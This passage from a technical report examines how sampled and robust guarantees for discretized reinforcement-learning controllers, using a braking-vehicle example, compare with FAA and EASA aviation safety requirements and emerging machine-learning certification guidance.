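In the vehicle example, the random case is the stopping distance on a given day, which is always 25 metres in the simulator. Suppose the real distance differs from this by 0.1 metres on average. With the boundary at 36 metres, the vehicle has at least 26 metres to stop in, a margin of 1 metre. The formula still allows violations on up to 10 per cent of days, because the stopping distance could be just over 26 metres on nearly one day in ten and 25 metres on the others. Reducing this to 1 per cent requires a margin of 10 metres, which means the vehicle drives one step less on every run. For a failure probability of one in a million, the margin would have to be a million times the average error, or 100 kilometres.

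### Robust Q-learning

Robust Q-learning applies the worst case at every step. For each state s and action a, the engineer specifies a set 𝒫(s,a) of possible transition distributions, and the algorithm looks for the table that satisfies

Q(s,a) = min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of E_P[ r + γ max_b Q(s′,b) ]

If the sets contain the real distributions, the resulting policy earns at least the value in the table. When the sets are balls of radius ρ around the simulator's distributions, the Wasserstein bound above implies that this guaranteed value is at most γL_Vρ/(1 − γ) below the simulator's optimum. For ρ = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and L_V = 5.26, the bound is 0.47 out of 10.

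The sets of candidate models can be short lists. *Q-Learning Under Finite Model Uncertainty* (Sester and Decker, 2026) gives the learner a separate simulator for each candidate. At each update, the algorithm picks the candidate that currently looks worst and draws a new transition from it. The table converges to the robust optimum, and the error bound separates a part that the engineer can observe from the error in estimating the candidates. The paper also shows that protecting against the listed candidates automatically protects against every random mixture of them. But the learner needs samples from all the candidates, so data from one real machine are not enough.

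A worst-case reward is not the same as safety, as the braking vehicle shows. Suppose the engineer lists a dry road and a wet one. On the wet road the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop, so it should brake between 50 and 60 metres. Braking there is worth 0. Driving on earns 1 on each of five steps before a collision that costs 6, which gives

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 − 0.590 × 6 ≈ 0.55

The robust policy therefore drives on. Below 50 metres, its worst case is a wet road, where a collision is unavoidable, so it delays the collision as long as it can. It brakes only in the last 10 metres and crashes on every run, even on a dry road where the ordinary policy would have stopped. If the penalty for a braking collision is 7 instead of 6, the robust policy brakes between 50 and 60 metres and stops on both roads. On a dry road, this lowers the reward by 1.9 or 2.71, depending on where it brakes.

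Instead of a list, the engineer can use a ball. Computing the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball looks difficult, but it reduces to a search over a single number λ ≥ 0:

min over P in the ball of E_P[V] = max over λ of { E[ min_y ( V(y) + λ|x − y| ) ] − λρ }

Here x is a next state drawn from the reference distribution, and λ sets the penalty for moving it to a worse state y. The algorithm therefore needs samples only from the reference simulator.

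*Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* (Lu, Sester and Zhang, 2025) applies this idea to continuous states, with a neural network in place of the table. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term that makes the calculation easier. The Sinkhorn distance also requires the engineer to choose a prior distribution. If the prior gives an event probability zero, such as an oil patch that nobody thought of, then so does every model in the Sinkhorn ball, however large the radius is.

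*Robust Q-Learning for Mean-Field Control Under Wasserstein Uncertainty in Common Noise* (Laurière, Neufeld and Park, 2026) uses a table of Q-values and explicitly bounds its discretization error. The problem is to control a large population of identical agents subject to the same random shocks. Each agent has finitely many states, but the shares of the population in those states vary continuously, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. The learned table converges to the robust optimum up to the discretization error, and a separate bound gives the number of iterations needed. In simulations of financial risk and epidemics, moderate robustness could improve results when the assumed distribution of shocks was wrong.

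This comes closest to a discretization certificate that also covers mismatch, but its assumptions are narrow. Only the distribution of the common shocks is uncertain, and the engineer must know how the agents respond to them. The discount factor γ must also be below 1/(2C), where C is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions. For C = 1, γ must be below 0.5, so a collision ten steps ahead counts less than a thousandth as much as one now.

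### Finite models with uncertain parameters

A ball of distributions is needlessly vague if an engineer knows the form of the equations but not all of their parameters. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) extends the sampled interval models from the previous section to linear systems whose parameters lie in a known range. For example, a drone might weigh anything between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms, with no information about which weights are more likely.

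The method picks a nominal weight, here 1 kilogram, and uses it to work out which target region each action can reach. It then computes a region that contains every possible difference between the nominal next state and the true one. Each sampled disturbance therefore leads to a box of possible next states instead of a point. For the lower bound on the probability of reaching a cell, the method counts only boxes that lie entirely inside the cell, and for the upper bound it counts every box that touches the cell. The planner then uses these bounds as before.

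In the experiment, the drone had to reach a goal within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. The noise was negligible, so any failure came from the drone's weight. Badings compared a robust policy, which planned for a range of weights, with one that planned for exactly 1 kilogram. The robust policy met its guarantee for every weight in the range and for some outside it. The 1-kilogram policy did not, and simulated drones that followed it left the safe region when they weighed 0.75 kilograms.

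The boxes make the model larger. In a heating problem with uncertain radiator power and two state coordinates per room, the finest grid had 82 million transitions instead of 52 million, and the computation took 8 minutes instead of 5. Badings could apply the method to at most three state dimensions, compared with six for the version without uncertain parameters. The worst case is also more pessimistic than necessary, because it allows the drone to be heavy in one cell and light in the next.

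A larger model also needs a smaller β per interval. At the 10⁻⁸ that Badings used, 82 million different intervals could have a combined failure probability of 0.82. Lowering β to 10⁻¹⁰ loosens the upper limit only slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4 percentage points above the observed frequency with the 20,000 samples used for the drone.

### Certifying again with field data

Testing the finished policy on the real machine gives a bound that does not depend on a simulator. If the policy completes 1,375 independent runs without a failure, its failure probability is at most 1 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. However, if the true probability is 1 per cent, the engineer should expect about 14 failures over that many runs, and each may destroy a vehicle.

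Engineers can use field runs to recertify the policy but not the cells. Recertifying the cells would require repeating the same gust from a nearby state, which nobody can do in the field or with recorded flights.

A field certificate also weakens over time. If wear changes the distribution of runs by a total variation distance of 0.002 per month, an ε of 0.01 grows to 0.02 after five months. To keep ε from exceeding 0.02, the engineer would have to repeat the 1,375 runs at least every five months, and would need evidence for the rate of 0.002.

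### Guarantees for one step at a time

Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, settle for a weaker guarantee that covers a single step. They assume that the engineer has only sampled transitions and knows neither the dynamics nor the disturbance distribution, whereas other data-driven methods for such systems often need Lipschitz constants. They consider safety guarantees over longer periods generally infeasible with so little information.

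The engineer draws N states uniformly from the safe region and observes one transition from each. The method then tries to fit a barrier function with m adjustable coefficients. If it succeeds, the guarantee has two layers. For all but a fraction ε₁ of safe states, the probability that the next state is unsafe is at most ε₂. This holds with confidence 1 − β if

N ≥ (2/(ε₁ε₂)) ( ln(1/β) + m + 1 )

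For ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁶ and m = 10, this is about 496,000 transitions. A more general version that allows nonlinear barrier functions would need about 7.9 million for the same problem.

This result does not need the barrier function. The function is negative outside the safe region by construction and can be zero everywhere inside, so the fit succeeds exactly when none of the N sampled transitions leaves the region. The engineer can therefore count transitions directly, as with the 459 clean scenarios, and about 138,000 transitions are enough.

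Because these samples can come from the real machine, a wrong simulator cannot invalidate the certificate. But the engineer must be able to start the machine anywhere in the safe region, including at its edge. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at every step, but the states a policy visits are not uniformly distributed, so a bound for a whole run again needs the factor M.

### Monitors that check the model during operation

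A run-time monitor compares the machine's behaviour with the model while the machine operates. In the Simplex design, a high-performance controller runs the machine until a monitor detects danger, and then a simpler verified controller takes over. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* instead starts from a computer-checked proof that a set of actions is safe under given equations of motion. One monitor checks whether the last observed movement fits the equations. As long as it does, a second monitor restricts the learner to the verified actions. When it does not, the proof no longer applies, and the learner may choose any action.

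They prove that if the equations are accurate, every state the learner reaches is safe, even during training. To test the method, they used Q-learning on a discretized state space to train a car to follow another car, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored learner's policy never crashed, while the ordinary learner's policy crashed from 10,492 of those states. But the monitored policy fell too far behind and lost the leading car from 12,375 states, and followed it steadily from only 473, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning.

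Fulton and Platzer also made the model wrong on purpose by randomly moving the cars closer together, with a probability of 5 per cent. The monitored policy then crashed from 5 starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. They tried a variant that rewards the learner for returning to conditions that fit the equations once the model fails. When they raised the probability of a disturbance to 50 per cent, this variant reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34.

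A monitor can only detect a mismatch that has already affected the machine's movement. On the wet road, the vehicle approaches the wall at constant speed until it brakes, exactly as the model predicts. The monitor therefore detects the weak brakes only when the vehicle uses them, at most 35 metres from the wall, but the vehicle needs at least 50 metres to stop, whatever the controller does. A brief test of the brakes at 95 metres would reveal the problem in time. The engineer also has to choose a tolerance for the monitor, because real sensor readings never fit the equations exactly.

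### Whether the uncertainty set is just another guess

All the methods that assume a bounded mismatch replace the unverified assumption that the simulator is exact with another unverified assumption, that it is wrong by at most ρ. Sester and Decker state that their guarantees apply to the specified set, and do not claim that this set contains the real distribution. Lu and colleagues describe the centre of their ball as a best estimate or guess. Calculating the radius from data helps only partly, because the radius then reflects only the conditions in the data, such as summer weather if all the flights took place in summer.

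The best reply is to leave the size of the set open and calculate how large it can be before the guarantee fails. For the braking vehicle, this takes one line of arithmetic. If it brakes once it is within a given boundary, the room it has left is at least the boundary minus 10 metres, and the weakest sufficient brakes follow from that:

| Boundary (metres) | Weakest brakes that always stop the vehicle (m/s²) | Average steps of driving given up per run |
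|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 36 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| 40 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| 45 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 60 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

(The table covers runs that start beyond the boundary.) The certificate then states a condition that a mechanic can check and a monitor can keep checking in service, such as "the brakes achieve at least 5.7".

This reply works for uncertainties that someone can measure, such as the mass of Badings's drone. It works much less well for a Wasserstein radius, because no instrument measures the distance between a simulator and the world. A finite sample of transitions gives only an estimate of that distance, for the conditions in which the engineer collected the sample.

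The reply fails for missing variables and events nobody has imagined, because the engineer cannot vary a quantity the model does not contain. Field runs can put an upper bound on the total probability of failures from such causes, but only down to about the rate that the number of runs can detect. If the vehicle meets an oil patch on one run in 10,000, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of the 1,375 test runs will include one.

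## How sampled certificates compare with aviation safety requirements

Aviation authorities require failure rates far below what 1,375 test runs can detect. On a large aeroplane, a failure that could destroy the aircraft may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. A sampled certificate cannot demonstrate that rate with real flights, and its violation probability ε is not a rate per flight hour.

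### Allowed failure rates and the flights needed to show them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the binding rule for large aeroplanes, which covers any system on board and would therefore cover a learned controller. A companion circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply. It sorts failures by their effects:

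| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | One-hour flights without failure needed at β = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁴ |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁸ |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

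(The FAA does not require a calculation for minor failures.)

The last column gives the number of flights required, ln(1/β)/ε, for one fixed policy and no failures in the sample. For ε = 10⁻⁹ and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.8 billion flights, which would take a single aircraft flying day and night 1.6 million years. Even at 99 per cent confidence, the number is 4.6 billion.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing a larger allowance among failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

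A simulator can produce 1.4 × 10¹⁰ flights in 16 years on one machine, or in six days on a thousand, assuming ten decisions per second of flight and a million simulated steps per second on each machine. But if the simulator leaves out a fatal event that happens on one flight in 100 million, the real rate is at least ten times the limit. Checking the simulator that closely with real flights would take about as many flight hours as testing the policy itself.

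Singh and Easwaran's tightest bound, 0.003 per run, would exceed even the limit for minor failures if each run were a one-hour flight.

### Failures and design errors

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, and allows only narrow exceptions. If a wrong command from the learned controller could by itself destroy the aircraft, no number of flights without a failure is enough, and the design needs a second safeguard.

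In defence of sampled certificates, ordinary flight software never passes a test at 10⁻⁹ either. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in the requirements, the design or the code. For functions too complex to test in every state, it accepts development assurance, a planned series of checks that find and correct such errors. The checks are stricter where an error could do more harm. Placing a cell boundary at 20 metres instead of 35 is an error of this kind, so a discretization certificate is more like a design review than a failure rate.

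However, the usual checks do not suit learned policies. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that existing standards call for tracing behaviour from written requirements down to the code. Nobody can trace the weights of a neural network this way. A Q-table is easier to read, but its entries also come from data rather than requirements.

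### From a sampled case to a flight hour

The FAA calculates the average failure rate by dividing the probability of a failure on a typical flight by the flight's length in hours. If the random case is a whole five-hour flight, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁹ therefore meets the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But if the failure can happen only during landing, the applicant may not average the risk over the hours of cruising, so a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing counts as 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit.

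If the random case is a single state, a controller that makes ten decisions per second visits 36,000 states per hour. Even if the policy visits states as often as they occur in the samples (M = 1), adding up the probabilities over those 36,000 states requires ε ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes 5 × 10¹⁴ clean scenarios.

This calculation counts every violation as a catastrophe, which is usually wrong for a discretization. For example, the plain six-cell grid for the braking vehicle often violated its constraint without causing a collision. To turn ε into a failure rate, the engineer also has to work out which violations lead to an accident.

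Averaging over operating conditions causes a further difference. The FAA usually expects applicants to assume that any condition for which the aeroplane is designed will occur, such as flight in cloud. Suppose a policy fails on one in 1,000 landings in cloud, and 2 per cent of landings take place in cloud. Scenarios from all landings give a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the applicant would have to use 10⁻³. The engineer therefore needs a separate certificate for each such condition. (The circular lists probabilities that applicants may use for some conditions instead.)

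### How a backup changes the requirement

An independent backup lowers the reliability required of the learned policy. The FAA gives an example of two components, one of which can fail without anyone noticing. If this hidden fault is present with a probability of 1/1000, the other component may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, because the two together fail at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If the first component is a monitor with a simple backup controller and the second is the learned policy, the policy needs 1.4 × 10⁷ failure-free one-hour flights instead of 1.4 × 10¹⁰.

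The multiplication is valid only if the two parts fail independently. The FAA treats failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Suppose 1 per cent of the policy's failures come from a faulty sensor that also disables the monitor. The combined rate is

10⁻⁶ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸

which is eleven times the limit.

A working monitor can also react too late, as it did on the wet road. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a joint study by manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, concluded that such monitors could keep a system safe if they detected and intercepted bad behaviour quickly enough.

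Demonstrating the factor of 1/1000 by sampling with β = 10⁻⁶ also requires about 13,800 dangerous situations, all of which the monitor must handle correctly. If the policy causes one such situation per million flight hours, ordinary flying takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ hours to produce that many, the same number of hours needed without a monitor. The backup reduces the testing needed only if engineers can create the dangerous situations on purpose or prove that the monitor and backup handle them. Such a proof is more realistic for a simple controller than for a learned one.

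### Current guidance on machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes its guidance as a series of concept papers. Issue 2, published in 2024, covers systems that assist humans or work alongside them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service, and does not yet fully address reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 3 that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, with comments due by 12 August 2026.

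EASA's first proposal for formal AI rules covers only supervised and unsupervised learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency will extend it to reinforcement learning later.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains no detailed certification rules for any kind of machine learning. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change in service, from "learning" systems, which do, and limits the first approvals to learned ones. A policy trained in a simulator and then frozen would count as learned.

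SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard that both authorities could adopt. It uses the industry's development assurance levels, which run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D, for those whose failure would have minor effects. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only offline supervised learning and only functions up to level C. A second issue will cover further techniques such as reinforcement learning. The committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026, but the web page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate analysis of reinforcement learning with a target date of 30 June 2027.

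The draft standard therefore does not cover a discretized reinforcement-learning controller for a function whose failure would be catastrophic, because of both the controller's learning method and its level. Adding a backup does not automatically solve the problem with the level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's level merely because it is part of a larger system.

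### Requirements proposed for reinforcement learning

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) proposed checking systems before deployment in simulators with different levels of detail, and using monitors and safety guards during operation. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) proposed a certification argument based on a statistical verifier that works with any type of model, and demonstrated it on vision-based landing.

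Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, wrote requirements specifically for reinforcement learning. They define four levels of their own, also called A to D, which depend on how much harm the system could do and how much authority it has. An applicant at level A must also meet the requirements of the lower levels. The table shows the two extremes:

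| Subject | Level D | Level A |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | examples of successful decisions | full analysis of which states lead to which actions, or use only in tested combinations |
| Training environment | declaration that it fairly represents operation | safe real operation or a high-fidelity simulator, with tests of all uncertainties |
| Aircraft or other agent | declaration that the training model is fair | training with real data, and safeguards against unexpected performance |
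| Actions | no forbidden actions in the most common states | no forbidden actions or temporarily bad states, and contingency plans |
| Hazards | tests of a fair number of cases | tests of all operating ranges and worst cases, and prediction of future hazards |
| Changes | declaration that existing functions still work | new certification after any change |

None of these requirements includes a failure probability or a sample size. They use words such as "fair" and "extensive", so the applicant and the authority have to agree on how many tests are enough. Ribeiro and colleagues called the framework a first step and had not yet applied it to a system close to deployment.

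Discretization has an advantage under these rules. For the algorithm requirement at levels A and B, Ribeiro and colleagues ask for a full analysis if the method uses a table, but they consider this impossible for methods that approximate the value function, such as neural networks. An engineer can check the action in every cell of a 1,000-cell table.

But a table can be easy to read even when the discretization is bad. The braking vehicle's first policy had only two entries, which any reviewer could understand, yet the vehicle hit the wall on every run. Ribeiro and colleagues also ask for an analysis of action sequences, which would reveal the collision if the engineer tracked the vehicle's exact position and not just its cell.

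### What a discretization certificate could support

The certificate most closely resembles a generalisation bound among the kinds of evidence that authorities ask for. Such a bound limits how badly a learned model can perform on cases outside its training data. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA asks for generalisation bounds and for evidence that the model behaves stably across its whole operating range, including edge cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants statistical measures of a model's expected error and of confidence in its output. ε and 1 − β could contribute to such evidence. The certificate is weaker evidence about edge cases, because they may be exactly the fraction ε of cases that it leaves out.

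The certificate could support the claim that the learned policy comes close to the best possible reward in the simulated environment, if it is combined with a PAC-MDP proof and a bound on how often the policy visits the exceptional states. That claim would be one part of a larger safety argument. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) provides a framework for building the larger argument and demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

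Several other parts of that argument need separate evidence, including the reward, which may be wrong. If the engineer of the braking vehicle enters a penalty of 1 instead of 6 for a collision while braking, the best policy drives on until the last 10 metres and hits the wall on every run. The grid and the learning algorithm can still meet their guarantees for this reward.

The software may also differ from the certified policy. If it reads the boundary of 35 metres as 35 feet, the vehicle brakes at 10.7 metres or less from the wall. If a faulty sensor overstates the distance by 11 metres, the vehicle also brakes too late, between 14 and 24 metres from the wall. The simulator may also model the brakes or the road incorrectly.

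### Approvals so far

The closest precedent that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the final decision. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations and recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new questions case by case. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention a discretization certificate or a PAC-MDP bound among this evidence.

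Industry is also interested in reinforcement learning for flight control. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes from a concept project at Turkish Aerospace for its Hurjet jet trainer. The company supplied the simulator and flight dynamics model.

Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Ribeiro and colleagues mention any approved or deployed component that relied on a sampled discretization certificate. They were not looking for one, though, so such a component may exist.
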